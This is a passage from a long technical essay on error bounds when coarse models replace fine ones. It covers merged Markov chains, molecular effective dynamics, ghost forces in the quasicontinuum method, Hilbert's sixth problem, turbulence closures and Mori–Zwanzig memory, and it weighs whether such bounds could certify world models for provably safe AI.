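Michel and Siegle compare their bounds with older conditions under which merging causes no error. Ordinary lumpability requires every state in a group to have the same total probability of moving to each group, and the idle and busy states do not meet this condition. Exact lumpability requires every state in a group to receive the same total probability from each group. The machine in the table meets this second condition, so the merged model has no error if the machine is equally likely to start idle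 or busy. Michel and Siegle point out that the older conditions are stricter than necessary. They also consider algorithms that search for groupings with low error bounds and try them on a range of models.

Every number in the machine's bound comes directly from the table, so a simple program could check the bound. Getting the table is the difficult part, because a thousand such machines have about 10⁶⁰² joint states, too many to search for the largest one-step error. A proof would have to use structure instead, such as the machines' independence of one another.

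### Effective dynamics for molecules

Chemists often describe a large molecule by a single coordinate, such as the angle around one bond. The detailed model tracks every atom. In a common version, the forces within the molecule pull the atoms towards lower energy while the surrounding liquid kicks them at random:

d*X* = −∇*V*(*X*) d*t* + √(2/β) d*W*

*X* is the list of all atomic positions, *V* is the energy, *W* is the random kicking, and β is one divided by the thermal energy, so it is smaller in a hotter liquid.

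In *Effective dynamics using conditional expectations* (2009), Frédéric Legoll and Tony Lelièvre studied how to build a coarse model of the coordinate alone. For each value of the coordinate, they average the forces and the strength of the kicks over all arrangements of the molecule that share that value, weighted by how common they are in equilibrium. In the resulting "effective dynamics", the coordinate moves as if the rest of the molecule were always in equilibrium given the coordinate's current value.

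Their error bound uses relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. In the simplest case, where the coordinate is the position of one atom along a line, the bound is:

*E*(*t*) ≤ ¼ × (βκ/ρ)² × (*H*(0) − *H*(*t*))

*E*(*t*) is the relative entropy between the coordinate's true distribution at time *t* and the one that the coarse model predicts. Each constant on the right has a physical meaning:

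- κ is the strength of the coupling: the most that the force on the coordinate can change when the discarded variables move by one unit.
- ρ measures how quickly the discarded variables reach equilibrium while the coordinate is held fixed. Mathematicians call it a log-Sobolev constant.
- *H*(*t*) is the relative entropy between the whole molecule's distribution at time *t* and its equilibrium distribution, so the last factor measures how far the molecule has relaxed since the start.

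For a curved coordinate such as an angle, the bound also has constants for how much the coordinate changes when atoms move and how much the strength of the kicks varies between arrangements with the same coordinate value.

If stiff springs hold the discarded variables in place, βκ/ρ is the coupling divided by the stiffness of the springs. When that ratio is 0.1 and *H*(0) is 1, *E* is at most 0.0025. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most 0.035. So for any range of values, the coarse model's probability that the coordinate lies in that range is within 3.5 percentage points of the true probability. This holds at every time *t* because both models settle into the same equilibrium.

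The bound becomes too large to be useful when the discarded variables are slow. If they have to cross an energy barrier ten times the thermal energy, ρ falls by a factor of about 22,000 and the bound grows by a factor of about 500 million. The chemist then has to choose a better coordinate, usually one that includes the slow variable.

A bound on probabilities at each single moment may also be too weak for safety, because people often need to know whether a quantity will ever cross a threshold during some period, which depends on the whole path. *Pathwise estimates for an effective dynamics* (2016) bounds the largest gap between the two models' coordinates up to time *T* when both run with the same random kicks. Averaged over many runs, that gap is at most *C*η, where η² ≤ 8*T*βκ²/ρ². For the stiff springs above, η is at most a fifth of the distance that the kicks alone would typically move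 the coordinate in the same time. The constant *C* comes from a Gronwall-type argument, the continuous-time counterpart of the sum over steps in the previous section, so it can grow exponentially with *T*.

These formulas are explicit, but their constants are hard to obtain for a real molecule. κ is a maximum over every arrangement of the atoms. In standard models of molecular forces, the repulsion between two atoms grows without limit as they approach each other, so this maximum may be infinite. Mathematicians can bound ρ for energies with a simple shape, but a protein's energy has many wells and barriers. A chemist can estimate both constants from simulations, but a simulation that never visits the worst arrangement gives no upper bound. *H*(0) also grows with the number of atoms that start out of equilibrium, and for thousands of them it can be so large that the bound is uninformative.

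### Ghost forces between atoms and metal

In those examples, a coarse model replaces a fine one everywhere. Engineers who study cracks in metal need both at once, because they must follow individual atoms at the tip of the crack, where bonds break, but can't simulate every atom in the sample. The quasicontinuum method, which Ellad Tadmor, Michael Ortiz and Rob Phillips introduced in 1996, tracks atoms near the crack and treats the rest of the metal as a continuous elastic material. The elastic model uses the same forces between atoms but assumes that the crystal around each point stretches evenly.

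In a perfect, undisturbed crystal, the net force on every atom is zero. The atomistic model and the elastic model each predict this correctly, but when they are joined, the combined model predicts a nonzero net force on some atoms.

One example is a long row of evenly spaced atoms, numbered from left to right. Each atom interacts with its nearest neighbours and also pulls on its second neighbours with a force of 0.1 units. Atoms numbered 0 or below are in the atomistic region, and the rest are in the elastic region. The method gives each atom half the energy of each of its bonds, then adds up the atoms' energies.

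Atom −1 has second-neighbour bonds with atom −3 on its left and atom 1 on its right. Both ends of the left-hand bond are in the atomistic region, so that bond counts in full and pulls with 0.1. But atom 1 is in the elastic region, where the model replaces second-neighbour bonds with an estimate based on the distance to the nearest neighbours. Only atom −1's half of the right-hand bond counts, and it pulls with 0.05. This leaves a force of 0.05 to the left on atom −1 that has no physical cause, which researchers call a ghost force. The same calculation gives ghost forces of 0.05 to the right on atoms 0 and 1, and 0.05 to the left on atom 2.

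In 2009 Matthew Dobson and Mitchell Luskin analysed the error that ghost forces cause in such a row. The forces distort the spacing beside the interface by an amount that doesn't shrink as the number of atoms grows, but the distortion decays exponentially within a few atoms. The root-mean-square error in the stretch over the whole row is therefore proportional to the square root of the ratio of atomic spacing to row length. For a million atoms, the error is a constant times one thousandth.

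That small average error is misleading about when the metal will fail, because a crack starts at the worst place in a crystal. Later analysis showed that the method can also mispredict the critical stretch, at which the crystal becomes unstable, and that this error doesn't shrink as the number of atoms grows either.

One way to reduce the problem is to compute the ghost forces in an undisturbed crystal and subtract them. Another is to take the force on each atom from the model for its own region. This removes the ghost forces completely, but the remaining forces no longer come from a single energy, so proofs that rely on energy, including many proofs of stability, no longer apply. A third is to blend the two models gradually over *k* atoms. Brian Van Koten and Luskin showed in 2011 that, with a well-chosen weighting, blending reduces the root-mean-square error by a factor that grows like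 *k*^1.5 and the error in the critical stretch by a factor that grows like *k*². With ten atoms, the factors would be about 32 and 100.

In a layered world model, errors can arise where two layers meet, even if each layer is accurate in its own region. A test on a system with a known answer, such as the undisturbed crystal, can expose these errors with little effort, but passing it doesn't bound the error near a real crack.

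### From colliding spheres to fluid equations

The most famous problem of this kind is to derive the equations of fluid motion from the motion of particles. David Hilbert included it in the sixth of the problems he posed in 1900. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) derives fluid equations from Newton's laws for a gas of hard spheres, through an intermediate layer that Ludwig Boltzmann proposed in 1872.

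The finest layer consists of *N* spheres of diameter ε in a box with sides of length 1. The spheres move in straight lines and bounce off one another without losing energy. The box is periodic, so a sphere that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side. The middle layer replaces the spheres with a density, which gives the proportion of spheres at each position with each velocity. The Boltzmann equation describes how this density changes as the spheres move and collide. The top layer is a fluid, with a density, a velocity and a temperature at each point.

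Mathematicians derive the Boltzmann equation from the spheres by letting *N* grow and ε shrink while keeping α = *N*ε² fixed. Up to a numerical factor, α is the number of collisions a typical particle has while crossing the box. Mathematicians then let α grow to derive the fluid equations. Collisions become frequent and fast compared with the flow (scale separation), so they push the velocities around each point into a bell-shaped distribution, which the local density, average velocity and temperature fully describe.

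The first step, from colliding particles to Boltzmann's equation, was the harder one. The equation assumes that two particles about to collide are statistically independent, but every collision makes the two particles dependent on each other. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that the equation holds for a short time by writing both it and the particle system as power series in time and matching them term by term. Both series diverge for longer times, but a fluid limit needs very long times because the number of collisions per particle must grow without bound.

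*On particles and waves* (Kenig, 2026) explains how the new proof overcomes this obstacle. The proof divides time into short layers, in each of which the series for the Boltzmann equation converges. The particles are no longer independent at the start of a new layer, so the proof tracks cumulants, which measure the departure from independence. Besides showing that the cumulants are small, it also has to keep track of the collisions that produced each dependence, because Newton's laws are reversible in time and Boltzmann's equation isn't.

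Deng and colleagues record these collision histories as diagrams. The histories that threaten the derivation contain re-collisions, in which particles already linked by earlier collisions meet again. Each re-collision multiplies the number of diagrams by a power of |log ε|, but it also multiplies the probability of each diagram by a small factor ε^γ, where γ is a positive constant. As ε approaches zero, ε^γ shrinks faster than any power of |log ε| grows, so the total contribution of these histories vanishes. To prove the probability estimate, they devised an algorithm that cuts each diagram into pieces with one or two collisions, whose probabilities they could calculate directly.

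In unlimited space, a fixed group of particles eventually flies apart and stops colliding, but in a periodic box the same few particles can collide any number of times. Deng and colleagues needed a new version of the algorithm to show that such collision histories are rare.

They proved that the difference between the particles' true density and the Boltzmann solution, added up over all positions and velocities, is at most ε^θ, where θ is a positive constant that depends only on the number of dimensions. Combining this with earlier work on the fluid step, they derived two sets of fluid equations. For a gas near equilibrium with a slow flow, they obtained the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations. The flow has size 1/α and the error is at most a constant times (1/α)^1.5, so the relative error is at most a constant times 1/√α. For faster flows, they obtained the compressible Euler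 equations, for as long as those equations have a smooth solution, which excludes shock waves.

The theorem concerns random starting positions and velocities, and some particular arrangements violate the coarse law. For example, reversing every velocity in a gas that had just spread out would make it contract again, which cannot happen under the Boltzmann equation. The link from spheres to fluid therefore holds only with high probability, and it is not a sound abstraction because the coarse model excludes some things that could happen.

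The derivation also covers only dilute gases. The spheres fill a fraction of the box proportional to αε, which tends to zero in the limit. Molecules in liquid water nearly touch, so the derivation can't supply the missing step for the water tank. *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the result describes a rescaled gas and "not a true fluid", and that Hilbert's problem remains open until there is a theory for all densities and a derivation that doesn't go through Boltzmann's theory. Deng and colleagues claimed to resolve only the programme that does go through it, so the disagreement is partly about what Hilbert meant. The restriction still matters for a world model, because most fluids engineers care about are dense.

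Kenig, who wrote his account in August 2026 to mark Deng's Fields Medal, also limits the theorem to a rarefied gas of hard spheres. He notes that attempts to connect particles and fluids directly, without using the Boltzmann equation, have so far succeeded only with extra assumptions such as artificial random forces.

### Limit theorems and computable bounds

Even for a dilute gas, the theorem doesn't give a numerical error bound for a real box of gas. It concerns what happens as ε approaches zero, but real molecules have a fixed size. An air molecule is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, so in a box one metre wide, ε is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound ε^θ would be just as small if θ were 1, but about 0.8, and almost useless, if θ were 0.01. Deng and colleagues prove that θ is positive but give no value for it. Kenig mentions a conjecture that the right exponent is just below 1, but a safety proof can't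 rely on that until it is proved.

The theorem also limits the gas's density and the length of time it covers. It requires the product of the collision rate α, the duration, and a constant *A* that bounds the size of the Boltzmann solution, with any factor below 1 counted as 1, to be far smaller than the square root of log |log ε|. For the box of air, that square root is about 1.75, while α alone is about 3 million. For the square root to reach even 10, ε would have to be 1 divided by a number with more than 10⁴³ digits. Deng and colleagues write that improving this condition seems hard with their methods.

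The count of re-collisions shows how a proof can succeed in the limit but fail at realistic sizes. For air, |log ε| is about 22. Suppose, for illustration, that each re-collision multiplies the number of diagrams by the tenth power of |log ε| and their probability by the square root of ε. The number of diagrams would then grow by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³, while their probability would fall only by a factor of 50,000. Their total contribution would therefore grow with every re-collision, unless ε were far smaller.

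Thorough testing in wind tunnels and on aircraft supports using fluid equations for air. A limit theorem helps explain why they work and identifies the quantities an engineer should check, such as the distance molecules travel between collisions compared with the size of the object. But the evidence that the error is small for a particular wing still comes from measurement.

A certificate needs a computable value, or at least a computable upper bound, for every constant in the error bound; a limit alone is not enough. The bound for the merged machine meets this requirement. The bound for a molecule's effective dynamics meets it for stiff springs and a few other simple energies, but not for a protein. The analysis of ghost forces can meet it for a row of atoms with simple forces, but the results that describe how the error scales with *k* do not specify the constants. In these examples, the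 bounds become harder to compute as the fine layer becomes more realistic.

### Does physics connect its layers?

In 2024, people debating whether formal proofs could make AI safe in the physical world disagreed about how well established the links between the layers of physics are. One side argued that physicists know how, why and how accurately quantum field theory gives rise to chemistry, and chemistry to the mechanics of fluids and solids. On this view, each step loses accuracy, but physicists know what the approximation leaves out and why that is acceptable, and they can check it with a more accurate calculation. For example, they ignore the gravity between molecules when calculating the freezing point of water because they can show that its effect is negligible.

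The other side replied that the approximations are specific to each application. A physicist simplifies one way for an optical fibre and another for friction or a semiconductor, and there is no general tool for deriving higher layers from lower ones. Much of the time, people don't know how two layers connect and fit the higher one to measurements, which often gives smaller errors than calculating it from the lower one. On this view, someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen ice could not predict the forms water takes when it freezes under pressure.

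The four results give both optimists and sceptics some support. The ghost forces were a legible error in the optimists' sense, since researchers traced them to half-counted bonds, calculated their size and reduced them. The merged machine also supports the optimists, because anyone can read its error from a table. But the remedies for ghost forces depend on the range of the forces and the shape of the interface, as the sceptics would expect. The effective dynamics of a molecule requires a good coordinate, which chemists usually find through experience with that molecule. The derivation for fluids, the most celebrated in the field, took more than a century and still does not cover water.

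The optimists' case has a further weakness when the goal is a guarantee. If a more accurate calculation changes the answer by 1 per cent, that is good evidence that the original error was about 1 per cent, but it doesn't set an upper bound, because both calculations may leave out the same effect. In one of the optimists' own examples, the standard method for calculating a semiconductor's band gap (the energy an electron needs to start conducting) gave values that were too low for decades. The optimists took this as a sign of honesty, since researchers clearly weren't adjusting their calculations to fit. That seems right, but researchers knew the values were too low because they had measured the gaps, which is the reliance on high-level data that the sceptics described.

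The two sides were partly answering different questions. The main defender of legible approximations claimed only that a computer with unlimited resources, running the known laws of physics, would get the freezing point of water right. He thought the sceptics were probably right about formal verification. Evidence from precise tests of atomic physics suggests that his claim about the freezing point is correct, but it doesn't bound the error of any coarse model that an ordinary computer can run.

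The sceptics also observed that engineers overbuild their systems to damp effects they have no good abstraction for. They meant this as evidence against the links between layers, but overbuilding may also help make a link provable. A designer who can choose the physical system as well as the model can sometimes add a part, such as the stirrer in the water tank, to create the scale separation that a proof needs.

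## What happens when the coarse equations do not close?

The turbulent air behind a wing contains eddies of every size, from the width of the wing down to a fraction of a millimetre, so its large and small scales aren't separated. A designer can't add that separation the way they can add a stirrer to a tank. Averaging the equations of such a flow introduces new unknowns that the averaged variables don't determine, which is called the closure problem. A closure is an assumption that expresses these unknowns in terms of the variables the model keeps.

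### The average of a product

Suppose the wind at some point blows at 8 metres per second half the time and at 12 the other half. Its average speed is 10, and the square of that average is 100. But the average of the squared speed is (64 + 144) / 2 = 104. The extra 4 comes from the fluctuations and cannot be calculated from the average speed alone, because a steady wind of 10 metres per second has the same average and no extra term.

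The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid motion, contain products of velocities because a moving fluid carries its own momentum along. In 1895 Osborne Reynolds split each velocity into a mean and a fluctuation and averaged the equations. If *u* and *v* are the velocities in two directions, *U* and *V* their means, *u*′ and *v*′ the fluctuations, and angle brackets stand for averages, then:

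⟨*uv*⟩ = *UV* + ⟨*u*′*v*′⟩

The last term is a Reynolds stress. It acts on the mean flow like friction between neighbouring streams, because eddies carry fast fluid into slow regions and slow fluid into fast ones. In three dimensions there are six such terms at every point, and the averaged equations don't determine them.

One can derive an exact equation for the Reynolds stress, but it contains averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, as well as averages that involve pressure. A much simpler equation, d*x*/d*t* = −*x*², shows why this never ends. Averaging it over many runs with different starting values gives:

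- d⟨*x*⟩/d*t* = −⟨*x*²⟩
- d⟨*x*²⟩/d*t* = −2⟨*x*³⟩
- d⟨*x*³⟩/d*t* = −3⟨*x*⁴⟩

Each equation needs the next one. To compute anything, the modeller has to stop somewhere and guess the first missing average.

Engineers accept this because the averaged equations take so little computation to solve. In *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows*, Dehtyriov, MacArt and Sirignano (2026) estimate that solving them takes ten billion times less computation than simulating every eddy in typical engineering systems.

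### What an eddy-viscosity closure assumes

The standard closure goes back to Joseph Boussinesq in 1877 and treats eddies as if they were molecules. Molecules that wander between neighbouring streams of fluid cause ordinary viscosity, a stress proportional to the difference in velocity between the streams. Boussinesq supposed that eddies do the same on a larger scale. For a flow in direction *x* whose mean speed *U* varies with height *y*, the closure is:

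−⟨*u*′*v*′⟩ = ν × d*U*/d*y*

The number ν is the eddy viscosity. The general version reduces the six unknown stresses to ν and *k*, the kinetic energy of the fluctuations. Engineers usually compute both from two further equations with coefficients fitted to experiments.

The analogy between eddies and molecules is weakest on the separation of scales, where the previous section's proofs were strongest. An air molecule travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, so it responds only to the flow right beside it. The largest eddies are about as wide as the flow and last long enough to carry the effects of conditions upstream. The closure nevertheless assumes that the stress depends only on the local velocity gradient at that moment. It also assumes that the stress lines up with the directions in which the mean flow stretches the fluid, and that any rotation of the mean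 flow has no effect.

*Direct Calculation of the Eddy Viscosity Operator in Turbulent Channel Flow* (2021) tested the assumption about rotation in a simulated channel, one of the simplest turbulent flows, by measuring how strongly the stress responds to each component of the velocity gradient. If rotation had no effect, two of these responses would be equal, but they had very different sizes, though the same sign. *A nonlinear subgrid-scale model for large-eddy simulations of rotating turbulent flows* (2019) also notes that the stress from small eddies is usually not aligned with the stretching. *Self-scaling tensor basis neural network for Reynolds stress modeling of wall-bounded turbulence* (2026) attributes large prediction errors in rotating and rapidly changing flows to this misalignment.

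Flow along a square duct shows the failure most clearly. Real turbulent flow there includes eight weak vortices that circulate fluid within the cross-section at about 1 per cent of the main speed. Under Boussinesq's assumption, this circulation is exactly zero for every value of the eddy viscosity, so fitting that value cannot produce it. The tank model that kept only the average temperature had the same kind of error.

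A small error in the stress can cause a much larger error in the velocity. Dehtyriov and colleagues cite a 2019 result for square ducts and for flow over a row of hills, in which changing the Reynolds stresses by 0.5 per cent changed the velocities by around 10 per cent. That is a sensitivity of about 20, in the terms used earlier for errors between layers.

### An exact coarse equation

In the 1960s the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hajime Mori found a way to write an exact equation for any chosen set of coarse variables. The stirred tank is simple enough to show the whole construction. Let *A* be the average temperature of the water above room temperature, and *D* the top half's temperature minus the bottom half's. With the heater off, heat escaping through the surface and the slower stirrer removing a tenth of *D* per minute:

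d*A*/d*t* = −0.001*A* − 0.0005*D*

d*D*/d*t* = −0.002*A* − 0.101*D*

The coarse model keeps *A* and discards *D*. Solving the second equation for *D* and putting the result into the first gives:

d*A*/d*t* = −0.001*A*(*t*) + 0.000001 ∫₀ᵗ e^(−0.101(*t*−*s*)) *A*(*s*) d*s* − 0.0005 e^(−0.101*t*) *D*(0)

The first term depends on the present. It is the cooling rate of a fully mixed tank.

The integral represents the effect of past cooling, which has left the top half slightly colder than the bottom and so slows the cooling now. The weight on each past moment halves about every seven minutes. Once the water has settled, this term accounts for the one-step error of 0.0004 degrees from the previous section.

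Physicists call the last term noise, although it isn't random here. It contains the starting value of the discarded variable, which the coarse model doesn't include. If the top began warmer than the bottom, the term speeds up the cooling at first and then fades.

The general equation has the same three parts. Write *L* for the operation that turns any quantity into its rate of change under the fine dynamics (not the stretch factor *L* of earlier sections), and e^(*tL*) for letting the fine dynamics run for a time *t*. *P* replaces a quantity by its best estimate from the coarse variables, for instance its average over everything discarded, and *Q* keeps whatever that estimate misses. For a coarse quantity *u*:

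d/d*t* e^(*tL*)*u* = e^(*tL*)*PLu* + ∫₀ᵗ e^(*sL*)*PL* e^((*t*−*s*)*QL*)*QLu* d*s* + e^(*tQL*)*QLu*

The first term on the right is the best estimate of the rate of change given the present coarse state. The integral describes how the coarse variables disturb the discarded ones at an earlier time, and how that disturbance develops and acts back on the coarse variables. The final term is the noise, which averages to zero over the discarded variables, so an equation for the average path needs only the first two terms.

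No information is lost, but e^(*tQL*) contains the difficulty the coarse model was supposed to avoid. It describes how the discarded part would evolve if its effect on the coarse variables were removed at every instant. For the tank, this is a single decaying exponential. For a turbulent flow, it is a problem with as many variables as the original, and it is harder to simulate because its equations don't correspond to any physical motion. A modeller therefore has to approximate the memory, and again needs an error bound.

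### How much memory can a model drop?

Zhu, Dominy and Venturi (2017), in *On the estimation of the Mori-Zwanzig memory integral*, derived such bounds for several approximations. They assume that the fine dynamics magnify quantities by at most a constant times e^(ω*t*), and that the dynamics of the discarded part obey a similar limit with its own growth rate.

The simplest approximation keeps only the most recent stretch of memory, of length Δ. If the two growth rates are equal, the error in the memory term is at most:

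*C* × (*t* − Δ) × e^(ω*t*)

The bound reaches zero only when the model includes the entire history. In the tank, leaving out everything more than an hour old changes the memory term by only about 0.2 per cent, because the weights fade so fast. The theorem does not guarantee a result this good, because nobody has proved that memory fades in general.

A second approximation differentiates the memory term repeatedly, which produces a chain of equations, and cuts the chain after *n* levels. The error is then at most:

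*C* × α₁α₂…αₙ × *t*ⁿ⁺¹ / (*n* + 1)!

Each α measures how much larger one level is than the level before. If every α stays below some fixed number, the factorial eventually outgrows the other terms as levels are added, and the error goes to zero for any finite duration. This can take many levels. With every α equal to 1 and a duration of 10, the last factor in the bound is 50 for one level, rises to about 2,800 for nine and falls to about 0.001 for thirty.

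For linear systems, the condition on the α's holds and Zhu and colleagues can compute the bound explicitly. For nonlinear systems in general, they prove convergence only over short times, and longer times require a separate argument for each system. When *P* is a full average over the discarded variables, the constants are also a problem, because there is no satisfactory way to compute the growth rate of the discarded part. Whether that part's evolution is mathematically well behaved, as the analysis assumes, is still an open problem.

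A computable bound may also be very loose. One of their examples is a linear system of three variables that settles to rest, so its memory term decays to zero. But the bound on that term is 0.1964 × (e^(1.1621*t*) − e^(0.6458*t*)), which grows to about 22,000 at time 10, for a quantity that started at 1.

They did find a much tighter bound for systems that conserve energy, such as molecules without friction, if the system starts in thermal equilibrium and *P* projects onto a single quantity. The weight on any past moment can't exceed the mean square of that quantity's rate of change divided by the mean square of the quantity itself. For a chain of masses and springs, this limit is 2, the same order of magnitude as the true weight. But the limit is the same no matter how long ago the moment was, so it can't justify ignoring the distant past. Researchers who simulate molecules often assume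 that the weights decay exponentially, but Zhu and colleagues call this assumption empirical.

Their numerical tests fit the theory. In the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection, they discarded one variable and approximated the memory. The predictions stayed accurate for a long time when the system settled to rest, but only briefly when it was chaotic. The same happened when they kept two variables of a 100-variable version of Lorenz-96.

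### Which coarse variables should a model keep?

All these bounds take the coarse variables as given. A better choice can leave less for the memory and noise to do, as the chemist's choice of coordinate did for a molecule. Agent foundations, a field that looks for a mathematical theory of agents and their world models, has produced a general criterion. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from two parts of a system, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a summary variable Λ. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

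- Mediation: once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the molecules in two well-separated regions, an observer can work out the temperature from either one. Given the temperature, the exact positions and velocities in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

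The two parts can also be one system at two times. Wentworth and Lorell consider a Markov chain in which one component of the state almost never changes over *T* steps while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The lasting component is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and the state *T* steps later. Mediation is the useful condition for closure. It means that once Λ is known, the present state provides no more information about the later state, so a coarse model that keeps Λ loses no predictive power *T* steps ahead. The mean velocity of a turbulent flow does not satisfy this condition, because the eddies also carry information about the later state.

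Their main theorem is that if one variable mediates between the parts and another is redundant across them, the first determines the second, because any information present in both parts has to pass through the mediator. A natural latent is therefore determined by every other variable that mediates. If two modellers make the same predictions about the gas, and each one's hidden variables fully explain how the regions are related, then the second modeller's variables must determine the first's temperature. In a layered world model, this would guarantee that an abstraction map exists, even from a finer layer that nobody has invented yet. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent can give this guarantee.

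Real variables meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem has a version that allows errors, measured in bits. The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which the parts are independent given the mediator. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after seeing one part. Given the mediator, the remaining uncertainty about the redundant variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

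In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is only approximately redundant, with an error of 0.058 bits, because a nearly fair coin may give different majorities. So the bias determines the majority up to about 0.12 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. It is poor for 1,000 die rolls treated as separate parts, but is likely to be much better if the rolls are split into two groups of 500.

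This is a real robustness result, but bits are an awkward unit for safety guarantees. A variable that records a fault occurring once in a thousand cases has a total uncertainty of only 0.011 bits, so by this measure any variable "approximately determines" it, even one that carries no information about the fault. The mediation error is also an average. At 0.01 bits, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the probabilities are right to within about 6 percentage points. The theorems also don't supply an equation of motion for the natural latent, and many systems have no useful one. They help a modeller choose variables, but someone still has to find the one-step error.

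### Closures learned from data

Since theory rarely supplies a good closure, many researchers now train one on accurate simulations. Dehtyriov and colleagues kept most of the physics by starting from an algebraic equation for the Reynolds stress that already allows for misalignment with the mean flow. They used a neural network to adjust the equation's seven fitted coefficients from place to place. The equation assumes that the directional structure of the eddies settles faster than the mean flow changes along its path. This is another scale-separation assumption, and it fails where the flow curves sharply or accelerates quickly.

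For the square duct, the training flows had Reynolds numbers of 5,000 and 17,800. The Reynolds number compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity, and flows with higher values are more turbulent. On four other flows, the trained version had a mean squared velocity error of 0.0036, compared with 0.0074 for the same equation with fixed coefficients. At a Reynolds number of 40,000, more than twice the highest in training, the error was 0.0038, compared with 0.0090 with fixed coefficients.

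They then tested flow over rows of hills, where the fluid separates from the surface and rejoins it downstream. One network was trained on a single hill shape, and another only on ducts. The table gives squared velocity errors in thousandths.

| Hill length relative to the training hill | Fixed coefficients | Network trained on one hill | Network trained on ducts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 3.01 |
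| 0.75 | 2.62 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 5.65 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | 8.18 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 10.49 | 1.02 | 0.58 |

A network trained on ducts could improve predictions for hills, which is impressive. But on the shortest hill both networks did worse than the fixed coefficients, while on the longest, which was equally far from the training shape, both cut the error at least tenfold. An engineer could not have predicted which result to expect from the distance to the training data. The tests also covered only steady flows on two-dimensional grids.

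The training method made a large difference. When Dehtyriov and colleagues trained the same kind of network directly on accurate flow data and then put it into the flow solver, the duct calculation failed. In use, the network received the solver's approximate flow, which differed from anything in its training data. To avoid this, they trained the successful version inside the solver.

A closure can also be accurate at a single moment and still make a simulation unstable. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, studied simulations of two-dimensional turbulence that follow the large eddies and need a closure for the small ones. One known closure reproduces the pattern of the true stresses with a correlation above 0.9, but it moved no energy between large and small eddies in either direction, and every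 simulation that used it became unstable. Eddy-viscosity closures have correlations below 0.5 but run stably because they drain energy from the large eddies, although they drain too much.

Jakhar and colleagues used an algorithm that searches 930 candidate terms for a short formula, and required the formula to match the energy transfer as well as the stresses. From 100 snapshots of each flow, the algorithm found the known closure plus one extra term. The correlation rose to about 0.99. The simulations were stable and reproduced the frequency of extreme events, provided the grid was fine enough to capture over 80 per cent of the enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls. The formula still captured only about 62 per cent of the energy transfer.

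The extra term is the next one in a Taylor series that researchers could have derived decades earlier. Its coefficients depend only on the width of the region over which the model averages, so they aren't fitted values that might fail elsewhere. The first omitted term is proportional to the sixth power of that width. This indicates how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer, but it doesn't give a numerical bound, because the term also contains steep velocity gradients that the coarse model can't resolve.

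Learned closures for the atmosphere have a harder task, because people want climate models to predict conditions that nobody has yet observed. NeuralGCM combines conventional equations for large-scale air movement with a neural network for everything smaller. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025), its developers trained it on weather from 1979 to 2017, using forecasts of six hours to five days. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that earlier researchers tested the model in simulations with a warmer sea surface everywhere. With 1 or 2 degrees of warming, the model reproduced several well-established features of a warmer atmosphere, but with 4 degrees, its results departed from what researchers expect based on physics.

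In 2018, O'Gorman and Dwyer trained a closure for moist convection on one climate and found that it failed in a warmer one, according to *Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy* (2026). A possible remedy is to choose inputs that change less between climates. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) examines using relative instead of absolute humidity. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which pushes absolute humidity beyond the values seen in training, while relative humidity stays mostly within its old range.

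Some learned closures also account for the Mori–Zwanzig memory term by giving the network a record of past coarse states. In *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026), one such network was trained on times 0 to 1 and had about the same error from 1 to 2, while the error of an older type of recurrent network grew noticeably. This is good evidence that the newer network stays accurate over twice its training period, but not over a hundred times that period.

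### Could a learned closure have an error bound?

None of these learned closures has a proven limit on its error across a stated range of conditions. The evidence for them is their measured error on test cases, sometimes with the spread between training runs. *Nonlinear projection-based model order reduction with machine learning regression* (2025) argues that the opacity of neural networks hinders rigorous error estimates. It recommends more interpretable methods, such as Gaussian process regression, but only as a step towards such estimates. Researchers can already work out error bounds in advance for older reduced models, which restrict the fine equations to a few fixed patterns of flow.

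Even a fully understood network would return only one stress for each set of inputs, but real flows with the same inputs can have different stresses. A sound closure would have to return the whole range. For a given *k*, ⟨*u*′*v*′⟩ must lie between −*k* and *k*, by elementary algebra. In ordinary flows along a wall its size is only about 0.3*k*, so this range is more than six times as wide as the stress itself. A model that allowed the whole range would exclude very little if velocities were as sensitive to the stress as they were in the ducts and hills. The range also depends on *k*, which is itself an average that needs a closure.

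## Are there systems for which no useful bound exists?

The lack of a proven bound for turbulence closures may only mean nobody has found one yet. Some systems, however, limit how well any model can predict them. In a turbulent flow, disturbances far too small to measure can probably affect the largest eddies within minutes, so better data soon stops improving predictions. And for certain idealised materials, no algorithm can work out the large-scale behaviour in every case, even from an exact description of the particles.

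### A horizon that better data can't extend

In ordinary chaotic systems, each tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the prediction horizon by the same amount of time. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that in some fluids, each further reduction adds less time than the one before.

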